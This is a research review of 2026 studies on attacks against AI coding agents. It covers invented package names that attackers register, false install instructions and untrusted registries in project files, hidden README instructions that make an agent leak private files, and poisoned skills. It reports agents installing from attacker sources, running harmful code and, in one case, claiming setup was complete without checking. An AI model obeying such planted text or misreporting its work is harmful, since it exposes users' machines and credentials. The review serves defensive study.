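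The experiment is too small to show that publishing such lists is safe. By Churilov's calculation, it could reliably have detected only a rise from about 1% to 10.5% or more. Few people may have seen the list, since the only known exposure is 20 downloads of an archived copy and one public copy of the repository.

It's also unclear how many of the 25 registrations had anything to do with language models, because the study didn't measure how often people register equally plausible names that no model has invented. Some people may have just wanted a sensible name for a new project. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of 22 of the packages. Of the other three, one contained malware and npm removed it, one was an openly declared name reservation, and one was empty.

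At least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. Thirteen were on npm, which has replaced them all with placeholders. The other ten were on PyPI, and their malware records date from before 2026. The attackers may have been ordinary typosquatters who never consulted a model. Still, the models continue to suggest the names after the registries have removed the malware, so a name's history is worth checking before installing a package.

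### Prompts that already contain a false name

A model can also repeat an invented name that somebody else supplies. Djire and colleagues collected nonexistent package names that various models had invented, 1,000 for Python and 1,000 for JavaScript. They put each name into a prompt that told the model to install and use the package, and reused the same names for Ruby and Rust. They tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

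On ordinary Python prompts, between 12% and 36% of the packages these models recommended didn't exist. With a false name in the prompt, the range was 66% to 80%. Models that did well on ordinary prompts were still highly susceptible to false names. Mistral 7B had the lowest overall rate without a false name, but adding one raised its rate by an average of 47.8 percentage points across the four languages.

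The higher figure measures something closer to obedience than invention, because a model that follows the user's instructions will repeat the user's mistake. The test is relevant to planted claims but doesn't measure them directly, because the user gave the false name in a direct order, whereas an agent would come across a planted claim in a file while working on something else.

Djire and colleagues also compared several defences that don't require retraining the model. The table gives the average Python rate across the eight models for three of these defences. "Most probable word" means the model always picks the most likely next word instead of choosing with some randomness. In a self-check, the model reviews and revises its own answer. With retrieval, the model receives information about five packages from the registry before it answers.

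| Defence | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a false name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 73% |
| Most probable word | 19% | 77% |
| Self-check | 19% | 53% |
| Retrieval | 11% | 38% |

Removing randomness didn't help against a false name, and four more elaborate ways of choosing the next word were also unreliable. None of these methods looks up whether the package exists. Retrieval gave the lowest rate in 16 of the 32 combinations of model and language, and the self-check did in 13. The self-check worked better for the more capable models, including Llama 8B, the largest tested. This may be encouraging for larger models, which the study didn't test.

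On ordinary JavaScript prompts, retrieval raised the rate of invented names for seven of the eight models, by an average of 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect that their npm index or its settings caused this. In the other languages, the ordinary prompts probably favor retrieval, because the researchers wrote them from the descriptions of popular packages, and retrieval searches those same descriptions. Even with retrieval, well over a third of the Python packages that the models named after reading a false name didn't exist.

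### Invented repositories and skills

Agents also fetch code from GitHub addresses, which include the project's owner as well as its name. Users often remember only the name. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the command to download each of 15 projects, without telling them the owner. The models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of answers for ten projects from 2025, and in 0.9% for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. Most of the recent projects were newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't know the owner and guessed.

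In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the named owner didn't exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered that account. This gives attackers a much bigger opportunity than invented package names do, but the projects were a hard test. All ten were popular and new, and the request left out information that a link would have supplied.

Agents did far better when they searched the web. Spira and colleagues ran Cursor CLI, a coding agent that can use different models, with several wordings of the request. When the agent searched first, 93.4% of its addresses were correct, and when it didn't, 99.1% were wrong. The agent chose whether to search, so the two groups of runs aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this wide is hard to explain unless searching helped.

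Agents vary widely in how often they search. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs on the recent projects and never gave a wrong address, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% and was wrong 71.5% of the time. The wording of the request also mattered, more than a developer is likely to expect. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and was wrong in 12% when the user told it to download a project, but it searched in 2% and was wrong in 98% when the user asked it to print the download command.

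Web search helps much less with skills, the packaged instructions that agents load for particular tasks. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked 12 combinations of model and harness to recommend skills for 15,000 requests. Eleven could search the web and were told to do so first. Between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names they recommended didn't exist in any skill registry or on GitHub. The average was 36.0% for models on their own and 36.9% for agents.

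Many invented skill names were ordinary descriptions of a capability. A web search for such a phrase finds many pages about the capability, which seems to confirm the name even though no published skill has it. When the researchers gave four open models a list of similar real skills with each request, the average rate of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. An agent therefore needs to search the registry where skills are published, not just the web.

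These percentages are not comparable with Churilov's, because Yuan and colleagues count each distinct name once. A real skill that an agent recommends a hundred times counts the same as an invented one it recommends once. Claude Code's rate was 34.6%, for example, but it declined to recommend anything for 90.9% of the requests and invented only 81 distinct names in the whole test. The study's totals are also inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues report 5,669 distinct invented names overall, few of them shared between systems, but their counts for the individual systems add up to more than 18,000.

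In a smaller test of skills, Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant, to install 14 skills by their display names. In 127 of 140 attempts, it settled on a name that nobody had registered. The researchers had picked most of the 14 because the names looked easy to confuse, so the result shows how bad the problem can get without measuring how common it is.

### From an invented name to an install

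By Churilov's figures, models invent 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names they mention, and people register about 1.1% of those inventions within six months. Roughly one package mention in 2,000 would therefore be an invented name that somebody has since registered. Only one of the 25 registrations is known to have been malicious. The estimate assumes that people register rare and common inventions equally often. A competent attacker would choose the common ones, so the danger could rise quickly if slopsquatting became popular.

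The estimate also assumes that the agent installs whatever the model names. An agent may avoid this by looking the name up, reading the project's existing code, or reacting to an error. In Bagmar and Saraf's control, a project imported Celery, a Python library for background tasks, but its documentation didn't name any package to install. All seven models inferred the right package from the code in every run. This was an easy case because Celery is well known and its import name is the same as its package name. A library whose two names differ would better test for the mistake that Churilov's correction exposed.

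Errors protect agents from an invented package name only while nobody has registered it. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests on a Rust project, the documentation misspelled a dependency, and the misspelled name was unregistered. The build failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 corrected the name without any sign of treating it as a security problem. If an attacker had registered the misspelled name, there would have been no error to correct. Checking that a package exists has the same weakness, so *Names Can Hurt* (2026) adds a classifier that examines the package's metadata. The weakness also applies to *PackMonitor* (2026), which restricts a model to the names of existing packages as it writes.

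Spira and colleagues tested the whole sequence for repositories by registering an address that models often invented for one popular project and putting harmless test instructions there. Across several coding agents, with 20 trials for each setup, the agent downloaded the researchers' copy and followed the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials. Some agents did so only after the user asked a routine follow-up question. The project was a favorable target for an attacker, so these rates are a poor estimate for the average download. Still, an agent can guess an address wrongly and then run a stranger's code without anyone planting false text in the user's project.

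Comparable figures for packages would have to come from agents using their usual tools. Churilov tested models without tools, and the paper notes that retrieval might eliminate the invented names altogether. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 looked up release data in most of its Maven runs. It did this to choose a version, but an agent that made those lookups would probably also have noticed a package that didn't exist.

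An invented name can also persist after the session that produced it. For example, react-codeshift, a made-up npm package, spread through shared agent skills. Later agents read the name in trusted guidance and have less reason to question it.

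## Experiments with false setup instructions

An attacker who can edit a project's documentation can put a wrong package name in the install instructions without waiting for a model to invent one, or keep the correct name and change where the package comes from. In July 2026 Bagmar and Saraf published a direct test of such edits. They built twelve small Python projects, each with working code and a trap, and asked coding agents to set them up without mentioning security.

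### Twelve altered projects

Six of the projects contain wrong package names, and three direct the agent to an untrusted registry. Of the other three, one lists versions with known vulnerabilities, one has a build script that changes pip's settings, and one raises an error message recommending an unrelated package. The researchers ran one of the registry projects in two forms, one with the registry on the agent's own machine and one with it at a public web address.

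The researchers tested nine pairings of harness and model in June 2026. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GitHub's Copilot CLI ran the same Opus and Sonnet models. Codex CLI ran GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4-mini. Cursor's command-line agent selected its model automatically, so its results can't be attributed to a particular model. Each pairing attempted most projects ten times. For four of the name tests and the version test, the researchers used ten different packages and ran each three times.

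A run counted as a catch if the agent avoided the trap or warned about it before installing anything. Fixed rules decided this by comparing the packages, versions and sources in the project's environment with the agent's transcript. A model helped label some runs where the ten results disagreed, but it couldn't override what the environment contained. In the name tests, a run failed if the agent issued the install command, because nobody had registered the wrong names and installing them would fail.

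Scoring a run by what the agent installed is much safer than trusting the agent's own report, but a catch doesn't always mean that the agent saw a threat. In one registry test, all ten runs of Opus in Claude Code count as catches, though the agent refused the untrusted source in four and simply installed everything from PyPI in the other six.

Bagmar and Saraf also tested the agents on projects without traps. Every agent installed the right packages and raised no false alarms, so the agents weren't catching traps just by being suspicious of everything. But there were only a few of these projects, and they can't establish a false-alarm rate for the untidy projects that developers work on.

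Most traps appear in a single project, so ten runs show how consistently an agent handles that project, but not how it would handle a different web address or cover story. Mixed results leave even that consistency uncertain. The researchers calculate that six catches in ten runs are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 31% to 83%.

### Misspelled and lookalike names

The agents caught 268 of 270 obvious misspellings in README files and all 270 misspellings with two swapped letters in a manifest. When the name in the README differed from the one in the manifest, every pairing caught the conflict in every run.

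Names that differed from the real one only by a hyphen or a dot were harder to catch. Cursor tried to install them in 28 of 30 runs. The eight other pairings did so in 25 of 240 runs, including only 2 of 90 for the three Codex pairings. More capable models weren't always better at catching these names. In Claude Code, Opus caught them in all 30 runs, but the mid-sized Sonnet caught them in only 19, fewer than the small Haiku model, which caught them in 23.

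At least one pairing failed on each of the ten names, so the result doesn't depend on one confusing package. One of the ten was a letter swap rather than a missing separator, but it accounts for only 2 of the 53 failures. A larger uncertainty is whether an attacker could use these names, since the researchers registered none of them and PyPI blocks some names. The figures therefore measure what agents would request, not how many of those requests an attacker could answer.

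Another ten misspelled package names came with an innocent-sounding explanation in the README. The agents tried to install these in 36 of 270 runs, compared with 2 of 270 for the obvious misspellings. The explanation may have caused the difference, but the test can't isolate its effect because the two sets used different packages and different errors. Sonnet caught 18 of 30 in Claude Code and all 30 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf report that Sonnet tended to run the README's install line in Claude Code, whereas in Copilot CLI it rewrote a manifest first. Rewriting the name may have given the model a second chance to notice the error.

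Agents did not reliably notice the problem even when one project's requirements file contained 377 misspelled names. Opus caught it in every run in both harnesses, as did Sonnet in Copilot CLI, but Haiku, GPT-5.3-codex and Cursor never did. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the perfect score on swapped letters to the agent having to read the names in a manifest. The results for this file suggest that their explanation is incomplete, because an agent can pass a requirements file to pip without reading it closely.

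### Untrusted registries

The agents were much worse at questioning where a package came from. The table shows how many of ten runs each pairing caught.

| Harness and model | Company registry with a fake public package | Registry on the same machine | Registry at a public address | Registry named in the requirements file | Registry set by a build script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
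| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column covers a case of dependency confusion, where a company registry supplies a private package the project needs but also a well-known public testing library under an inflated version number. The five pairings that ran Claude models caught this every time, and the others rarely did. Bagmar and Saraf first describe this as a split between harness families, but in their conclusion they describe it as a split between model families. The second description fits better because two different harnesses gave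 the same result with Claude.

Some agents in this test may have avoided the fake library by luck. Splitting the installation into separate commands can keep the library out, but the researchers write that agents did this to avoid version conflicts, not because they suspected the registry.

When Opus caught the local registry in Claude Code, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, found code that searched for credentials, and refused to continue. In a failed run, Sonnet reported that setup was complete without ever opening the package. Inspecting a package this way takes extra work and helps only if the harmful code is visible in the package.

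A registry on the developer's own machine is also a somewhat unfair test, since developers run local copies of registries for good reasons. Bagmar and Saraf left this test out of a later experiment with security prompts because they couldn't distinguish a missed attack from ordinary use of a local registry. The public address is less ambiguous because it was a disposable one, of the kind people use to expose a temporary server. Six of the nine pairings still installed from it in every run.

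Reading the relevant file helped but wasn't enough. Agents that read the requirements file line by line found the extra registry, while those that passed it straight to pip had no chance to. In the build-script test, Haiku often quoted the added registry in its output but mistook it for internal company infrastructure.

Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models mistakenly treat extra registries as configuration rather than as a warning sign because such registries are common. Excluding well-known alternatives such as PyTorch's registry, they estimate that between one and a few thousand public repositories in each language's ecosystem use a source they would call untrusted, though many of those sources are probably honest.

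### Swapping the harness

Two comparisons in the study keep the model and the project files the same and change only the harness. Opus 4.8 caught the local registry in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. (The 1 out of 10 in the table comes from a separate batch.) Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI, where it caught the public registry in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 0 of 10 in Claude Code.

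Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. If the harness made no difference, a split as lopsided as the first would occur about once in 9,000 attempts, and one as lopsided as the second about once in 90,000. The study allows 26 such comparisons, thirteen for each of two models, and some would differ by chance alone. Both gaps remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

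The swap is therefore good evidence that something about the harness changed the outcome, but it can't show what, because changing the harness changes the standing instructions, tools, permission rules and the way results return to the model all at once. Two companies may also run the same model with different settings, such as how long it reasons before acting.

Bagmar and Saraf argue that the first result arose because Claude Code normally shows the user a command and waits for approval, which gives the model a moment to act on its doubts. But they ran every test non-interactively. They ran Claude Code in print mode, which Anthropic documents as non-interactive, so nobody was looking at a preview. Some other part of the permission system may have mattered, but the experiment didn't vary it. They attribute the second result to the security-minded instructions built into Copilot CLI, which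 is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test without those instructions.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* by changing only how each harness handled permission requests. They tested six harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot, all running the model GLM-5.2. Two of their coding tasks came with maintenance notes that falsely presented harmful actions as required steps. When the harness sent permission requests to a reviewer, 29.2% of the harmful effects they checked for occurred, compared with 95.6% when requests were approved automatically. The rate was higher with automatic approval in all six harnesses.

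The result shows that a checkpoint can make a large difference when the reviewer actually examines the command, but the reviewer here was a second language model, so we can't tell how well a person would do. A checkpoint may therefore explain Claude Code's result, but this hasn't been tested.

A harness that helps one model may not help another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared harnesses on ordinary coding tasks and reran the same pairings of model and harness to see how much results vary between identical runs. Some harnesses affected the pass rate, but whether they raised or lowered it depended on the model. Bagmar and Saraf's security results are similarly uneven. Moving from Claude Code to Copilot CLI protected Sonnet in the public registry test, made no difference to Opus there, and made Sonnet less secure in the build script test. Anyone choosing an agent for its security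 would need test results for the exact model and harness they plan to use.

### Known vulnerabilities and late warnings

All nine pairings installed package versions with known vulnerabilities in all 270 runs. The runs covered ten packages, including the popular libraries `requests` and PyYAML. The researchers had checked that each old version still installed and loaded properly, so the agents had no technical fault to avoid by choosing a newer one.

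This failure has less to do with deception than the others, because the manifest specified an exact version and the user had asked the agent to install what the manifest listed. Vulnerable entries are also common where no attacker is involved. Bagmar and Saraf's rough count of GitHub repositories that request a recent vulnerable release came to 155,000 for 20 Python packages and 519,000 for 20 npm packages. A version number lowered by an attacker would be hard to notice among so many neglected files.

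Opus named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI, but only after installing the package. In the other seven pairings, the agent never mentioned one. Bagmar and Saraf call warning about a package only after installing it "install-then-flag", and they count it as a failure because the package's code may already have run. Of the 91 failures in the four tests with ten names each, 68 were of this kind, although an error about the unregistered name may have prompted some of those warnings.

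The value of a late warning depends on the package. If a malicious package has already copied the developer's passwords, the warning can only limit the damage by prompting the developer to change them. With a vulnerable library, the developer still has time to upgrade. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge this difference and report late warnings separately from silence. But their headline score, which is zero for all nine pairings, doesn't reflect it, so Opus looks no more useful than an agent that said nothing.

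The models seem to have the knowledge they need. According to Bagmar and Saraf, the models can describe these vulnerabilities when asked directly, and a prompt to check versions changed the outcome in a small follow-up. The paper also reproduces a session in which Opus installed a misspelled package at a user's request and then, when the user asked whether it had verified the package, listed every check it had skipped. The session is weaker evidence than it seems, because the user's question revealed what was wrong, and it is easier to name a missed check than to think of it in the middle of another task.

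### npm and Cargo

Bagmar and Saraf repeated some of the tests on npm and on Cargo, the package manager for Rust. They used Opus and Sonnet in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI. Opus refused to install from an npm registry at a public address. It installed the package from a local npm registry and from an untrusted Cargo registry, and warned afterward. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed from all three sources without a warning. npm's newer default settings would block the install script that the npm test relied on.

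The npm results differ slightly from the Python results, although the researchers describe them as an exact match. Opus in Claude Code caught the local Python registry in every run, but it installed from the local npm registry before objecting. The general weakness carries over to other package managers, but an agent that does well with one may not do well with another.

Tests with misspelled package names gave similar results, though from very little data. In the npm test, which used only one name, Opus caught the misspelling in every run, but Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed the package silently, despite having caught 59 of 60 obvious misspellings in Python. The equivalent Rust test provides little evidence about whether Sonnet and GPT-5.5 notice misspellings, because they corrected the name only after the build failed.

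A separate experiment suggests that agents' warnings depend partly on what the package manager prints. Opus and GPT-5.5 were each told to create a new project and install a vulnerable package version, with 20 different versions for each package manager. They installed every one. With pip and Cargo, which print nothing about vulnerabilities, neither model mentioned any. npm prints a security report after installing, which Opus passed on to the user in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in only one.

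Opus had warned, unprompted, about vulnerable Python packages in 28 of 30 runs when setting up an existing project in Claude Code, but it gave no warnings in 20 runs when asked to install a package version with pip in a new project. The packages and the wording of the request both differed, so either could explain the missing warnings. Because such a modest change was enough to stop them, the warnings are not a reliable safeguard.

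### Advice in error messages

All nine pairings avoided the package recommended in the planted error message in all 90 runs. The agents had two good clues: neither the README nor the manifest listed the package, and the project already contained the module that the message described as missing. Codex often loaded that module without triggering the error, so some of its perfect score comes from runs that didn't test its response to the message.

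A demonstration from the same month suggests that Bagmar and Saraf's conclusion that agents treat program output as untrustworthy is too broad. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla, asked Claude Code to get an ordinary-looking Python project running. The agent installed the requirements, hit an error, and applied the fix the error message suggested. The fix fetched hidden instructions from outside the project and ran them, which gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

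0DIN's *clone this repo and i own your machine* describes that step as routine error recovery. The suggested fix was one of the project's own commands and didn't involve an unfamiliar package, so there was no mismatch with the manifest for the agent to notice. One demonstration can't show how often this would work, but it suggests that the perfect record in the experiment came from spotting an out-of-place package rather than from a general distrust of error messages.

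### Harmful instructions in README files

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a cruder kind of tampering in *You Told Me to Do It*. For a collection called ReadSecBench, they took README files from 500 real GitHub projects, 100 for each of five programming languages, and inserted an instruction to send a private file elsewhere. They gave the files to Anthropic's computer-use agent, which ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could operate a whole desktop. An attack counted as successful only if the private data reached an outside server, which happened in up to 85% of trials.

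Results varied with the conditions, and the "up to 85%" figure isn't a strict maximum. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* gives about 91% for one arrangement of the files. The main comparisons used three sets of 200 randomly chosen files, but a breakdown by type of action rests on only seven trials for each figure. In that breakdown, a direct file transfer succeeded in four to seven of the seven trials, while sending the same sort of file by email succeeded in one or two. The agent seems to have given more weight to how the data was sent than to the fact that private data was leaving the machine.

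Evidence from other agents is less direct. Kao and colleagues tried four agent systems, and only Anthropic's completed the leak. Another wrote a working transfer command, but its sandbox blocked the connection. In 46% to 79% of cases in a separate simulation, four older models called a function that would have leaked data. No data left a machine, so these percentages measure attempted leaks and aren't comparable with the 85%.

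ReadSecBench has limited bearing on dependency choice. Its inserted text is closer to a prompt injection than to a planted claim, and it asks the agent to upload a private file, which has no obvious place in project setup, whereas installing packages is the main purpose of setup. An agent that uploads the file would probably also accept a false package source, but one that refuses could still accept the false source, as many of Bagmar and Saraf's agents did. Better results on this benchmark therefore wouldn't show that agents had become better at choosing dependencies.

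The study also had 15 participants at a European university each review three README files, and none identified the inserted instruction as an attack. In 24 of the 45 reviews, participants did not comment on the instruction. In 18, they criticized only its grammar or phrasing, and in three, they expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

Kao and colleagues conclude that people can't detect such instructions under natural conditions. But their participants, only six of whom (out of 15) came from computer science, were asked to find sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. The researchers didn't mention security, to avoid prompting people to look for it. The participants also didn't have to run any of the steps, and someone about to send a private file from their own computer has more reason to wonder why the project needs it. The result is decent evidence that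 an ordinary proofreading pass will miss a harmful line, which matters for projects that accept documentation changes after a light review.

Bagmar and Saraf tested no people, and these reviewers can't serve as the missing comparison because they only had to edit the instructions, while the agents had to carry them out. Tschacher's count of mistaken installs can't serve either, because there was no total to compare it with. Bagmar and Saraf argue that agents reverse the human pattern, resisting the misspellings that have long fooled people while accepting bad sources. That may be true, but nobody has given agents and people the same projects to set up.

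### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the twelve projects on newer models. The results are for particular versions of models and harnesses in June 2026, and Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, the model that Sharma and colleagues used to study version choice. Newer models may well do better on untrusted registries, but the large differences between the pairings in June are a reason not to assume it.

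The closest later study is *Beyond the Payload*, published in August 2026. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues put secret-stealing code in 20 real projects and gave agents one of four jobs, with permission to act without asking. Codex running GPT-5.4 leaked the secret in 24.9% of runs when it set up the project, 45.5% when it ran the project's tests, 14.8% when it added a feature and 8.6% when it fixed a bug. Each figure comes from about 480 runs.

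These agents had to recognize harmful code in the project itself, which is a different problem from checking a false name or source. The setup figure isn't strictly comparable with the other three, because the harmful code was in a configuration file for the setup job and in a test file for the others. Among those three, the results seem to depend heavily on the job, since an agent told to run the tests usually executes the file, while one fixing a bug often doesn't need to. Bagmar and Saraf tested only setup requests, so their results may not predict what happens when an agent adds a dependency halfway through another task.

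*Beyond the Payload* independently supports two of their findings. GPT-5.4 leaked the secret less often in the OpenCode harness than in Codex, which also suggests that the harness affects the outcome. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings but no clear drop in leaks, often because the agent gave the warning after the harmful code had run.

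## Experiments with false project conventions and agent skills

Bagmar and Saraf put their false text in files that an agent reads for one setup task. A false rule in a project's standing guidance can affect every later task in the project, because Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md file at the start of every session and other agents do the same with AGENTS.md.

These files consist of instructions, unlike most of a README, and agents tend to follow them. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four agents on real coding tasks with and without the files. The files didn't significantly change how many tasks the agents solved, but the agents followed the instructions well, and the extra work raised costs by over 20%. But *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a test in which agents complied with 67% of AGENTS.md rules when the rules were only in the prompt.

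Persistent guidance may also be harder for a developer to notice. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini an insecure coding preference, either in long-term memory or in the request itself. ChatGPT wrote vulnerable code at similar rates either way, 64% from memory and 61% from the request. But it warned about the danger in only 28% of the vulnerable answers when the preference came from memory, compared with 67% when it came from the request. For Gemini, the warning rates were 15% and 58%. The study tested chat assistants from 2025 rather than coding agents, but a rule in a project file is similarly out of sight when the developer types a request.

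Developers often copy guidance between projects. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of rules files for the Cursor editor, found lines taken from shared templates, similar projects and the documentation of dependencies. Someone who writes a template can therefore influence projects they have no permission to edit. A false coding rule also wouldn't look unusual in a project's agent instructions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 repositories, estimates that 89% of those with agent instructions have rules about the code itself.

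### Harmful examples inside skills

A skill usually contains written instructions, code examples and sometimes scripts. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would copy harmful actions from a skill's code examples and configuration templates. They built 1,070 skills containing such actions, most of which a language model wrote based on 81 that experts had made by hand. In each test, they asked an agent to process a file using one of these skills.

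The researchers tested eight pairings of five models with four harnesses. One harness, the open-source agent OpenHands, relied on the model's own caution in these tests. The table shows how often each agent ran the harmful code and how often it only wrote it.

| Harness and model | Ran the code | Wrote it only | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% |
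| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 2.4% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.3% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7% | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 27.1% | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.5% | 1.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 7.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 9.8% | 6.5% |

Qu and colleagues report that the examples got past the agents' defenses in 11.6% to 33.5% of runs, while explicit malicious instructions succeeded in 0% under strong defenses. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the range covers all eight pairings and counts code that an agent wrote as well as code that it ran, while the 0% counts only code that ran and was measured only for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. On a like-for-like basis, explicit instructions succeeded in none of 1,070 runs and the examples in 25 (2.3%). That difference is unlikely to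 be chance, but it is much smaller than the reported figures imply, and the experiment doesn't show whether it holds for other agents.

The low end of the range is also misleading. It comes from Codex, where 61% of runs failed for technical reasons and were counted as failed attacks. In the Codex runs that finished, the agent wrote or ran the harmful code about 30% of the time. Among setups with few technical failures, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had the lowest rate, at 13.5%.

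The harness mattered, as it had in Bagmar and Saraf's tests. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code eleven times as often in OpenHands as in Claude Code. In Qu and colleagues' table, Sonnet ran 25 skills' harmful code in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands. This suggests that the harness mattered for Sonnet too, although Qu and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model makes it nearly redundant, because only five skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. Most of the additional cases must have been ones where Sonnet had already written the code in Claude Code but hadn't run it. Sonnet seems to have benefited from two different safeguards, its own refusals and a harness that stops the code from running.

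Nearly half of the skills attacked the supply chain, for example by redirecting a package manager. Only one skill's code ran with all three models in Claude Code. That skill added an outside registry to pip's settings, and every model treated this as ordinary environment setup. Bagmar and Saraf's agents made much the same mistake with registries in project files. Of the 25 skills whose code Sonnet ran in Claude Code, 18 (72%) tampered with configuration or the supply chain, compared with 53% of the whole collection.

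These rates apply only once a skill is loaded. The researchers didn't test how often a developer or agent would choose a poisoned skill from a marketplace, though people have found malicious skills in circulation. Sonnet 4.6 judged the results, including its own, but two experts who reviewed a tenth of them largely agreed with its judgments.

### Skills that steer the choice of package

A skill that contains no harmful code can still do damage by recommending the wrong library. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered skills to make models favor a chosen package when writing ordinary Python programs. They counted how often that package appeared in the models' imports, install commands or dependency files.

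The researchers tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters on four sets of coding prompts. In the main test, they tried to get the models to use a new package instead of `requests`. They compared skills refined by an automated search with baseline skills that openly told the model to prefer the new package. Each range below covers the four sets of prompts.

| Model | Open recommendation | Refined skill |
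|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2–13% | 39–79% |
| Phi-4-mini | 5–19% | 21–36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 15–67% | 32–90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 10–63% | 52–94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 17–88% | 62–100% |

Liu and colleagues call these "targeted hallucination rates", but the models were following project guidance about which library to use, as they are meant to, rather than inventing anything. The largest model may have been the most susceptible because it was probably the best at following instructions. A stronger model isn't necessarily safer here unless it also checks the guidance it is given.

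When a skill openly recommended a misspelling of `requests`, the misspelling appeared in at most 14% of responses, probably because the models corrected it. The refined skills raised the rate to between 61% and 100%, but it dropped to zero when the researchers removed or heavily obscured the package's name. Reviewers can therefore look up the packages that a skill recommends, even if they can't tell whether its reasons for recommending them are honest.

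Skills refined on one model often worked on others. Among the three Qwen models, many of the success rates exceeded 80%, and some reached 100%. Liu and colleagues conclude that using a variety of models won't remove the threat. But three of their five models come from the same family, and Qu and colleagues found that only 1.6% of their skills got past all three models they tried in Claude Code. The results may differ because Qu's skills contained plainly harmful actions, which some models recognized, while a library recommendation shows few signs of harm.

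That could also explain why most scanners missed the altered skills. Of three tools that analyze a skill's text and code without running it, two found nothing and one rated the skills low risk. Three of four tools that use AI models or agents also missed them. The fourth flagged every skill, as did a commercial sandbox that runs the skill and monitors its behavior. After the researchers revised a skill in response to the tools' findings, that AI tool no longer flagged it and the sandbox rated it suspicious instead of malicious. The comparison covers only malicious skills, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the successful tools would have flagged.

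The experiment is better evidence about model behavior than about the danger to a developer today. The models are small and dated by current standards, some of the prompt sets seem to have had only a few dozen prompts, and the main tests did not limit how conspicuous the altered text could be. The experiment also stops at generated code, so no agent looked the package up, tried to install it or asked for approval. Each of those steps could have exposed the false recommendation or let it through. A closer test would come from Lulla and colleagues, who have registered a study of how configuration changes the libraries that Claude Code and Codex add, according to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*.

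### Imitation of insecure code

A project's conventions can be unwritten, and a programmer who joins learns them by reading the existing code. Agents do the same. If that code contains a security flaw, an agent may copy the flaw even if nobody meant to deceive it.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in how secure the related code was. In the first experiment, agents wrote the server side of a web application in a repository that already held up to five similar applications. The new application didn't depend on the others, and the request didn't mention them. Three models attempted each of the 96 tasks three times in each condition.

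Insecure neighboring code reduced the share of applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with an empty repository. Secure neighboring code raised it by 4.4 points. Flaws that couldn't arise in the new application had little consistent effect, so the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than become generally careless.

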